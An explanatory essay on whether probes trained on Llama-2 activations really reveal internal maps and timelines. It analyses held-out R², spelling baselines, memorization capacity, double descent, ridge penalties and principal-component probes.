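# Can a probe invent the map it finds? Control tasks, selectivity and probe capacity in tests for spatial and temporal knowledge

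## What does a coordinate probe do, and what has been claimed from it?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal numbers of a larger model. The property is often a category, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A coordinate probe predicts a position on a scale, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, the year a person died, or the date a song came out. When the predictions are also accurate for names the probe wasn't trained on, researchers commonly conclude that the larger model represents geography or history.

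The larger model here is a language model, a neural network trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, the length of this list, d, is 4,096 for the smallest version and 8,192 for the largest.

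Nobody chooses what the individual numbers in an activation mean, because they result from training, but there is reason to expect them to contain geographic information. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) gives the example of Loughborough and Market Harborough, two English towns that are close together. The Wikipedia pages of both mention "market town" and "Leicester" within the first two paragraphs, so a network that has to predict the words around either name will probably have similar activations for the two.

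### From a name to a score

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. Their data cover entities, meaning named places, people, works or events with a known location or date. In the basic version, they run an entity's name, such as "Caspian Sea", through the model with nothing before it except the marker that opens every text. The model processes text from left to right, so within the name only the last token's activation can reflect all of it. They save that activation at every layer and ignore the others.

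Doing the same for n entities and stacking the results gives a table A for each layer, with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, holds the answers. The Caspian Sea's row contains its latitude and longitude, roughly 42 degrees north and 51 degrees east. For dates, Y has a single column.

A linear probe is a set of weights W, one for each component of the activation and each coordinate. To predict a latitude, it multiplies every component by its weight and adds up the products (usually with a constant on top). Fitting the probe means choosing the weights:

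$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training entities. The second is the ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they compute how well the probe predicts each training entity when it is fitted to all the others. The language model stays frozen, so only the weights in W are fitted to the coordinates.

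A good fit on the training entities says little, since the probe has seen their answers. The score that counts comes from entities that the researchers set aside before fitting. It is the held-out R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for a held-out entity, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, always guessing the mean gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. The root-mean-square error equals $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the targets, so it is about 0.3 standard deviations at an R² of 0.91 and 0.8 at an R² of 0.36.

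Places on a world map are so spread out that a probe can have a high R² and still miss by hundreds of kilometres. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained such probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and tested them on 5,984 held-out places. R² was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, but the median error was 758 km, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. For historical figures, R² was 0.78 and the median error was 95 years, in data that cover nearly 2,800 years.

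### Six datasets and their scores

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates, which differ considerably in scale. The world places come from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes and buildings whose articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years. For the United States they added counties, zip codes and colleges, and for New York City they used the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges, housing projects and other places. The date datasets cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, with at most 350 from any decade; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

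Two details of the data affect how a probe's score can be interpreted. First, some entities are near-duplicates, such as two buildings on one campus or two songs by one singer, and a probe trained on one could do well on the other for that reason. The New York split therefore keeps all the buildings in a complex on the same side, and the split for works does the same with all the works by one creator. Second, some place names include their location. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reordered these names ("Iowa's Dallas County") so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the state is still in the input, and the model can carry it forward to the last token.

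In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well the names alone predict the probes' targets, without using the language model. Garg trained simple predictors on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, with the same entities and train-test split as the probes. The last column of the table gives the held-out R² of the best predictor. The other scores are from linear probes on activations 60% of the way up the stack of layers.

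| Dataset | Entities | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
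| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

The probe scores look reproducible, and the disagreement is over how to interpret them. Barenholtz reran two of the probes for the 7B model on the released data and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, against the published 0.88 and 0.79. Garg reran the New York probe and got 0.218, against 0.219.

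Accounting for spelling changes the interpretation of some rows much more than others. For world places, spelling leaves 0.39 of the variance unexplained, and the 70B probe explains about 77% of that remainder. Most of the remainder must therefore come from something the language model adds to the letters, whether that is a map or merely the knowledge of which country a town belongs to. For New York, the 70B score of 0.359 lies inside the 95% interval for spelling alone (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B score lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its best relative performance on New York, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. But names of public places in New York often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply make better use of those. An R² of 0.36 would have been more impressive on songs and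 books, where spelling alone reaches only 0.16.

In the study, probe scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 clearly beat Pythia, a family of smaller research models that Gurnee and Tegmark also tested. They suspect that the gap comes from the amount of training text (2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia). Probes with a nonlinear layer scored only slightly higher than linear ones. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered scores noticeably.

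### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later models are more capable. Researchers have probed newer models for coordinates, but with different data and often different probes, so it is hard to tell whether the scores have changed.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the broadest check in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, training ridge probes on 17 open models from five families, including Qwen3 and Mistral-Small-24B. Held-out R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and fell to about zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. These scores are much lower than Llama-2's in the table, but the study used only 45 cities, with 36 at a time available for training. Estimates from so few cities are bound to be noisy, which may be why model size seems not to matter. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest (72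 billion) scored 0.58 and 0.45. The drop after shuffling shows that the probes found a real link between activations and positions, but not what kind of link, because shuffling also scatters cities in the same country.

In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Decoupes and Guille fitted ridge probes to 100 French cities and measured the error in kilometers on 900 others, for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Errors tended to shrink with model size, as in the 2023 results, and compressing the parameters to 4 bits increased them. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that a prompt asking where the city is helped a lot. They probed the last layer rather than a middle one, which might explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested that.

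*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. It uses nonlinear probes, with descriptions of locations from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London as input. The models predicted location better after they were fine-tuned on such descriptions. The study tests what fine-tuning adds within one city, and it gives no figure comparable to 0.911.

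Later papers still use the original datasets and model as a common reference. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), for example, uses the 2023 places dataset and Llama-2-7B.

### The claim, and three ways to get the score

Gurnee and Tegmark framed their study as a test of whether a language model has only a huge collection of superficial statistics or has coherent representations that reflect the real world. They report evidence for coherent representations and conclude that modern language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". A world model here is a compact internal account of the process that produced the training data.

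They also limit the claim. They "conjecture, but do not show" that a causal model rests on the map and timeline, which are not yet such a model themselves. They add that accurate prediction on held-out names shows that the information is available to a linear probe, which does not imply that the language model uses it. As separate evidence of use, they offer single neurons that track location or date. They also point out that a probe might be combining simpler features into the property it predicts.

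Papers citing the result have not always repeated these qualifications. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, cite the study as having shown that language models form spatial and temporal world models, and set out to extend it. Others doubted from the start that the result was very surprising. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, recalled that far simpler word vectors already captured relations such as country to capital, and that earlier, smaller models had produced map-like layouts of places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) likewise treats easy decoding of coordinates as something word vectors and large models share. If so, a high probe score is weak evidence that a model has learned something only a large model could.

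The question behind this disagreement is where the score comes from. There are three candidate explanations, which differ in how much of the score they attribute to the probe.

The activations may already hold a map of the places before anyone supplies coordinates. If so, they shift steadily along one direction in the d-dimensional space as places lie farther north, in Peru just as in Norway, and along another as places lie farther east. The probe has to find those directions and convert the model's units into degrees.

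The activations may instead hold simpler facts, from which the probe builds a map. Gurnee and Tegmark describe this case themselves. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country that is on only for places in that country. To predict latitude, a probe can give the French feature a weight of 46, the Japanese one 36 and the Peruvian one −9, and add up the weighted features. It then places every French town at 46 degrees north, near the middle of France. The probe gets the fact that the town is French from the language model, but it learned from the labels that France lies north of Japan, and by how much. A probe for dates could use features for centuries in the same way.

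These two cases are less distinct than they look. Gurnee and Tegmark expect to find a kind of mesh, in which the model represents a place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several levels of detail. Such a mesh would be hard to tell from a list of countries if it had very few points, but could fairly be called a map if it had very many.

The remaining possibility is that the probe memorized the answers. A linear probe on the largest Llama-2 has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, which, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, leaves room for "substantial memorization". Memorizing single entities, however, cannot produce the scores in the table. A probe that has stored the latitude of Toulouse through some quirk of its activation fits the training data better but is no better at predicting the latitude of a held-out town such as Grenoble. Storing the latitude of France does improve the prediction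 for Grenoble, through a weight that hundreds of French places in the training data support. Because a random train-test split puts French towns on both sides, a high held-out score rules out a probe that has only memorized towns, but not one that has memorized countries.

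## When can a probe fit any set of coordinates?

The number of training entities, n, and the length of the activations, d, determine exactly how much a linear probe without a ridge penalty can memorize. The published probes have a penalty, so the unpenalized probe is a worst case.

Suppose a researcher wants the probe to reproduce the latitude of every training entity exactly. Each entity adds one equation, and the probe has d weights with which to satisfy them all. A solution exists for any latitudes whatsoever if n is at most d and the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. One solution is

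$$w = A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} y$$

where A is again the table of activations and y is the list of n latitudes. The matrix $AA^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of activations, and it has an inverse exactly when the activations are linearly independent. Multiplying w by A gives $AA^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y = y$, so every prediction equals its label. Geography plays no part in this. The same formula would fit the latitudes of the wrong towns, or the towns' telephone codes. (The probe's constant is one more free number, so it can usually fit d + 1 entities.)

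*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes linear independence as the generic case when there are more dimensions than data points. The obvious exception is two places with the same name. With nothing before the name, they have the same activation, so no probe can put them in different positions. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, and Gurnee and Tegmark dropped such duplicates unless one place had at least twice the population of the next.

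For Llama-2-7B (d = 4,096), a training set of 3,000 distinct names therefore gives a training R² of 1, whatever the labels are.

### More entities than dimensions

With 5,000 names there are more equations than weights, and an exact fit is generally impossible. The probe can still fit a lot, even if the targets are random. To see how much, think of the n latitudes as a single point in n-dimensional space. Subtracting their mean removes one dimension and leaves n − 1. As the weights vary, the probe's predictions for the training entities cover a flat d-dimensional slice of this space, and least squares picks the point in the slice that is closest to the latitudes. The training R² is the share of the latitudes' squared length that lies inside the slice. Random latitudes point in no particular direction, so each of the n − 1 dimensions has the same share on average, and the slice covers d of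 them:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2_{\text{train}}] = \frac{d}{n-1}$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that, for normally distributed targets, R² follows a Beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − 1 − d)/2. For 5,000 names and d = 4,096, the mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is only 0.008. The formula for the mean also applies to real latitudes shuffled among the places, because shuffling favors no direction either.

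*Linear Model and Extensions* also covers leverage, a more direct measure of memorization. An entity's leverage is how far the probe's prediction for it moves when its own label moves by one unit, and the average over the training entities is (d + 1)/n. Suppose the training data put Toulouse one degree too far north. A probe trained on 3,000 places would move its prediction for Toulouse by the full degree. The typical shift would be 0.82 degrees with 5,000 places and 0.13 degrees with 31,668 (four fifths of the world dataset).

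For places outside the training data, a probe fitted to random targets does worse than guessing the mean. Its weights are pure noise, so its predictions vary for no good reason, and this variation adds to the error. Let σ² be the variance of the targets, which is also the error from always guessing their mean. For a new activation x, the prediction has variance $\sigma^2 x^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} x$. If the activations are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, then $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ equals $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$ on average. Averaging over x as well makes Σ cancel, which leaves $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. The held-out R² is therefore about

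$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{n-d-1}}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove the error formula used here in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Hastie and colleagues show that when n is greater than d, the error doesn't depend on the directions in which the activations vary most. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the results are approximations.

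The table gives the numbers for d = 4,096. The last column applies the same theorem to targets with a real signal, for which the best possible linear probe would explain 90% of the variance.

| Training entities | Random targets, training R² | Random targets, held-out R² | Real signal, held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.32 | 0.19 |
| 3,000 | 1 | −2.7 | 0.39 |
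| 4,000 | 1 | −42 | −3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | −4.5 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.83 |
| 31,668 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.89 |

(Below 4,096 entities there are many exact fits. The figures there are for the fit with the smallest weights, and they assume that activations vary equally in all directions.)

On random targets, the held-out score is negative in every row, including those where the training fit is perfect. This is true well beyond linear probes and Gaussian activations. Let y be the target of a new entity, μ the mean of the targets and ŷ the prediction of any probe at all, even a lookup table. If y is independent of everything the probe learned from, then

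$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat{y})^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}[(\hat{y}-\mu)^2]$$

The second term can't be negative, so the expected error is never smaller than the error from guessing the mean. A small test set may give a positive R² by chance, but one with thousands of places won't give 0.88. Memorizing individual entities therefore can't produce a high score on new entities that are unrelated to them.

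Spare capacity tends to lower the published scores. Suppose an unpenalized probe trained on 31,668 places had a held-out R² of 0.881, the published figure for Llama-2-7B. Under the table's assumptions, the best possible linear probe would reach about 0.896. The difference is the accuracy lost by estimating 4,096 weights from limited data. The loss would be much larger with the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-2-70B and four fifths of the New York dataset (about 15,900 places), where an unpenalized probe would fit 52% of the variance of random targets but have a held-out R² of about −1.1.

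The argument puts no limit on what a probe can gain from related entities, such as other towns in the same country.

### Why the error peaks when n equals d

In the last column of the table, the held-out score rises to 0.39 at 3,000 entities, collapses to −3.3 at 4,000, and is back at 0.45 by 5,000. This pattern is usually called double descent, because the test error falls, rises sharply and falls again. Most work on it keeps the data fixed and adds parameters. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) instead keeps d fixed and adds data, as a researcher does when collecting more names for the same language model. In its simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the test error peaks at 1,000 training samples, so adding samples makes the predictions worse as the total approaches 1,000.

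The peak comes from noise in the targets. For a probe, noise includes any part of a latitude that isn't a linear function of the activation, so it is present even if all the coordinates are correct. When n is far below d, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, noise included, and some of them are small. As n approaches d, the choice narrows to a single exact fit, which usually has very large weights. Nakkiran's explanation is that once there are nearly d activations, a new one lies almost entirely within the span of the earlier ones, so the probe has to put a very large weight on the small remaining component to fit the new label exactly.

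A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose one town has the activation (1, 0) and lies at 40 degrees north, and another has the activation (1, 0.01) and lies at 50. The only exact fit has weights of 40 and 1,000. A third town with the activation (1, 0.1) then gets a latitude of 140 degrees, which doesn't exist. With a hundred towns, an exact fit would no longer be possible, and least squares would give a moderate second weight that is roughly right for most of them.

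Statisticians and physicists knew about the peak long before it had this name, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) documents. It also appears in probes for dates. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the test error of an unpenalized probe trained on 60 word vectors, one per year, peaks when the vectors have 60 components.

For a study with a few thousand names, the danger is a misleadingly low score. A researcher with 4,000 names and an unpenalized probe on Llama-2-7B could get a negative R² even if the best possible R² is 0.9, and might conclude that the model has no geographic information. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because the peak moves with d. If two models both encode latitude with a best possible R² of 0.9, the same formulas give probes trained on 8,000 names an R² of 0.80 for the model with 4,096 dimensions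 and −3.3 for the one with 8,192. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak, so there is good reason to distrust such comparisons when they don't use one.

With a few hundred names or fewer, n is usually far below the peak, and the main problem is that the training fit is uninformative. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had only 100 prompts for a probe with 8,192 inputs. The probe used Llama-3.3-70B's activations to predict whether the model would answer a request with a clarifying question. Because a perfect fit to the training prompts was guaranteed, Jalal-Kamali scored the probe only on prompts outside its training data, penalized large weights, and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.87, where chance is 0.5, and none of that layer's shuffled runs did as well.

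Probes in small coordinate studies have done better than the table would suggest. If activations varied equally in all directions, a probe with the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly would have an expected held-out R² of only n/d, even without noise. With the 36 training cities of Wu and colleagues, n/d is below 0.04 even for activations with only 1,024 components, yet their ridge probes scored at least 0.43. This is probably because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the directions related to position are among the stronger ones. Hastie and colleagues find that the error behaves very differently when the variation is uneven, and in one of their models it keeps falling as the ratio of dimensions to data points grows. If this explanation is right, location accounts for a sizable part of how the activations of city names differ, although a city's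 country could account for much of that.

### Probes with a nonlinear layer

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of an activation's components. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has a layer of simple nonlinear units between the activation and the prediction, so it can also compute nonlinear combinations of the components. Gurnee and Tegmark used 256 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the components and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The prediction is a weighted sum of these outputs.

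On Llama-2-7B, this MLP probe has 4,096 × 256 weights into its units, 256 × 2 weights from them to latitude and longitude, and 258 constants, or about 1.05 million parameters. The linear probe has 8,194. The 31,668 training places have 63,336 coordinates, so the MLP has about 17 parameters for each coordinate. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to what a nonlinear probe can fit, but the MLP could very likely memorize most of the coordinates. Hastie and colleagues recall a well-known 2016 experiment in which researchers trained large neural networks to fit completely random labels without error.

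An expressive probe can learn the task itself, which Garg lists among the reasons why a high probe score doesn't settle what a model represents. An MLP could take facts that the language model stores separately and compute a position from them, by a rule that also holds for new places. This differs from memorizing single entities, which would lower the MLP's held-out score just as it lowers a linear probe's. Suppose one feature of the activation indicated the hemisphere (+1 for north, −1 for south) and another gave the distance from the equator. Latitude is the product of the two, which an MLP can approximate, so it would score well on held-out towns, while a linear probe would do much worse.

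The table shows how much the held-out R² changed when Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the linear probe with an MLP probe, at 60% of the model's depth.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| US places | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
| New York City places | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
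| Songs, films and books | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| News headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

The MLP scored higher than the linear probe in nine of the 18 cases and lower in the other nine. It never gained more than 0.02, and its largest loss was on headlines with the 7B model, where it scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564.

These losses can't mean that the activations contain less information for an MLP. Four of its 256 units are enough to reproduce a linear probe for latitude and longitude exactly, so the best possible MLP is at least as good as the best linear probe. A lower score has to come from the fitting, either because the MLP picked up noise in the training data or because its training stopped at a poor solution. Overfitting seems the more likely cause, since it costs more when more of the variance is unpredictable, and the three largest losses are all on datasets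 where the linear probe left a good deal unexplained for that model or for every model. (The 13B model's small gain on headlines doesn't fit this pattern.)

Each difference in the table is therefore a gain from nonlinearity minus a loss from fitting a larger probe. A difference near zero could mean that both are small or that they cancel. The MLP beat the linear probe for all three models only on the world places dataset. These gains are small, but they amount to 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained. One possible reason is that latitude and longitude are angles on a globe. If a model represented places by their position in three-dimensional space, a linear probe could recover these angles only approximately.

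*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual rule for such comparisons: a high linear score suggests that the information is linearly encoded, and a large gap in favor of the MLP suggests a nonlinear encoding. By the same logic, Gurnee and Tegmark take the small differences as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

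The weaker version is well supported. With 31,668 places and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe couldn't have reached 0.88 on new places unless a weighted sum of the activation's components tracked position. The results also count against the hemisphere example and others like it, in which the probe has to do substantial computation. Adding about a million parameters to the probe barely raised the score, so whatever the probe contributes to the score, a weighted sum can contribute nearly all of it.

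The stronger version is about how the language model arranges places internally, and there is much less evidence for it. Linear decoding doesn't require a straight arrangement. Years can lie along a curve through many dimensions, and a weighted sum of each point's coordinates can still come close to the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* shows this for word vectors.

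A linear probe can also succeed when the activations contain no map. If they held only one feature per country, an MLP could do no better than a linear probe. We therefore can't tell from near-equal scores whether the countries' positions came from the language model or from the probe's training labels.

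## How far does ridge regularization restrain the probe?

Ridge regularization keeps all of a probe's weights but penalizes large ones, with a strength set by λ. With λ = 0 the fit is ordinary least squares. Any positive λ gives exactly one solution, even with more dimensions than entities, and a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that the penalty typically excludes the probe's constant. In practice, researchers subtract the mean from the targets and from every component of the activations before fitting, so predictions shrink toward the mean of the training labels. If the penalty covered the constant too, predictions would shrink toward zero, and a strong penalty would date every historical figure close to year 0.

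The penalty doesn't shrink everything equally. A singular value decomposition describes the centered activations by a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The squared singular value s² of a direction is the sum of the training entities' squared positions along it. Ridge multiplies the least-squares fit along each direction by

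$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}$$

so it hardly touches directions with s² far above λ and nearly removes those far below it. The sum of these proportions is the probe's effective degrees of freedom. The table shows the proportions for five directions at three penalties.

| s² | λ = 0.1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
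| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

At λ = 10 the probe still has five weights, but only about as much freedom as an unpenalized probe with two or three. With the penalty, the effective degrees of freedom, df, replace d. The average leverage, which is how far an entity's own label moves its prediction, falls from about d/n to about df/n. The probe can fit at most 2df/(n − 1) of the variance of random targets in the training data. For 31,668 places and 500 effective degrees of freedom, that is about 3%, compared with 13% for an unpenalized probe on Llama-2-7B.

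### Choosing λ

The training fit can't guide the choice of λ, because it is always best with no penalty. Leave-one-out error can, and for ridge it needs only one fit per candidate value. If an entity has leverage h, its error when the probe is fitted without it is

$$\frac{y - \hat{y}}{1-h}$$

where ŷ is the prediction of the probe fitted to all the entities. Hastie gives a short derivation, which works as follows for Toulouse. Fit the probe without Toulouse and call its prediction for the town y\*. Now put Toulouse back with y\* as its label. The probe already predicts that value exactly, so the fit doesn't change. Then replace y\* with the true latitude y. The label has moved by y − y\*, so the prediction moves by h times that amount, to ŷ = y\* + h(y − y\*). Rearranging gives the formula.

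Dividing a place's training error by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, gives its leave-one-out error, which reveals memorization. The average leverage for an unpenalized probe on 5,000 places is 0.82. At that leverage, a town with a training error of only half a degree has a leave-one-out error of 2.8 degrees.

When the targets are random, nothing predicts them better than their mean, so leave-one-out tuning tends to select the largest λ available. The resulting probe predicts roughly the mean for every input, and its held-out R² is close to zero, whereas an unpenalized probe's would be clearly negative. This is probably why the ridge probes of Wu and colleagues scored about zero on shuffled coordinates, despite being trained on only 36 cities.

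Theory gives the same limit. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes a result by Dobriban and Wager for the case in which neither the activations nor the signal has a preferred direction. If each activation component has a variance of 1, the best λ is d times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. For d = 4,096, the best λ is about 455 if a linear probe could explain 90% of the target's variance and 4,096 if it could explain half. It grows without bound as the signal vanishes.

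The next table shows how much a well-chosen penalty helps under the same assumptions, again with d = 4,096 and a best possible R² of 0.9.

| Training entities | Held-out R², no penalty | Held-out R², best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 4,000 | −3.3 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 31,668 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The collapse near n = d disappears, and more data always helps. In the last row the penalty makes almost no difference. So ridge probably has little effect on the published scores for world places, while a study with 4,000 names would depend on it entirely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which changes the numbers and can change the best penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* notes that the best λ can be zero or negative in some high-dimensional problems.

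### Where the tuning goes wrong

Leave-one-out tuning compares only the values of λ that the researcher supplies. If the best value is larger than all of these, the search returns the largest one and the probe is regularized too weakly. The default values in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, are 0.1, 1 and 10. Barenholtz searched 20 values up to 1,000 for most of the analyses, but widened the range to 100,000 for language-model activations and for the places and figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. When the search selects the largest λ available, the range may be too narrow, although this result is expected on random targets.

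No single grid of λ values is safe for every model, because the right λ depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies every s² by 100, so the same λ becomes 100 times weaker. The problem is worse when a few components are much larger than the rest, as often happens in language models. If one component has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, a penalty that halves the fit along the ordinary components keeps 99.99% of the fit along the large one. Researchers can avoid this by dividing every component by its standard deviation, but that also magnifies components that are mostly noise. Neither option seems right in general, so a study should say whether it rescaled the components.

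Near-duplicate names cause a different problem, because leaving out one building on a campus tests very little if the building next door is still in the training data. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) analyze the general case in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*. They find that generalized cross-validation, a variant of leave-one-out that uses the average leverage for every data point, misjudges the error on new data when the training points are correlated. They also show that test points correlated with the training data make a probe look better than it is.

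This matters for the New York dataset, where the train-test split keeps complexes of buildings together but the leave-one-out tuning removes single entities. The tuning can therefore favor a λ that lets the probe memorize complexes, which doesn't help on the test set. As a result, λ is probably somewhat too small and the published score somewhat too low. The same applies to songs, films and books, where the split is by creator. For world places, near-duplicates can fall on both sides of the split, so the published score may be slightly too high. Leaving out a whole complex or creator at a time during tuning would remove the mismatch in the datasets that have such groups.

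Tuning λ well doesn't prevent an inflated score if the researcher tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score, since part of that layer's lead is luck. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer on a held-out fifth of the training data, then refitting on all the training data and using the test set once. This procedure selected layer 24 of 32 in Llama-2-7B for both places and figures. With nearly 8,000 test places, luck can't add much anyway, but with a few dozen cities, the best of 32 layers could look considerably better than it is.

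### Large weights and false geometry

All of these problems have remedies, but even with a perfect λ, ridge can't rule out an invented map. It penalizes large weights, and a probe can invent a map without them.

Suppose the activations contain a feature of strength a that is on for 500 French towns in the training data, and a quirk of the same strength that is on only for Toulouse. The French feature has an s² of about 500a² and the quirk has a². With λ = 10a², ridge keeps 98% of what the probe learns about France (500/510) and 9% of what it learns about Toulouse alone (1/11). The penalty strongly limits how well the probe can memorize single entities but barely limits how well it can memorize countries, and only memorizing countries can raise the held-out score.

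Ridge also does not, by itself, favor placing countries in their true locations. Suppose the activations held only country features, all equally strong, and the data had as many places in Peru as in France. Swapping the two countries' latitudes in the labels would swap their weights in the probe, but the sum of squared weights and the quality of the fit would stay the same. The penalty does favor a true map if the activations already contain one, because a single direction for north can replace many country weights. Without such a direction, the penalty does not stop the probe from building the map out of country features.

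Atanasov and colleagues call the general pattern a spectral bias, meaning that ridge more readily learns functions that follow the directions in which the data vary most. Differences between countries seem to lie along such directions. Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations of world places. The test data cover 273 countries and territories, and their differences can span at most 272 of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, or about 7%. On average, a country direction therefore has at least three times the variance of a direction in the full space, which makes it easier for a ridge probe to use.

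### Cutting to k principal components

A blunter way to limit a probe is to keep the k principal components with the most variance in full and drop the rest, whereas ridge reduces the use of each component gradually. In the five-direction example, k = 2 would give proportions of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An advantage of this method is that its hard limit is easy to state. Without a further penalty, a probe on k components fits k/(n − 1) of the variance of random targets, or about 1% for 300 components and 31,668 places.

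Gurnee and Tegmark used such probes to address their worry about memorization. They varied k and measured R² and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. Rank correlation rose much faster with k than R² did. They take this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They think the relevant features must be strong enough to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the additional components to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or dates. They also observed that the first several components separate types of entity, which would explain why the first few are not enough.

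Part of the gap between rank correlation and R² arises because they use different scales. When a probe's predictions have the right mean and spread, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49. If rank correlation behaves similarly, it will be higher than R² even when the predictions need no conversion. Comparing R² with the squared rank correlation would be fairer.

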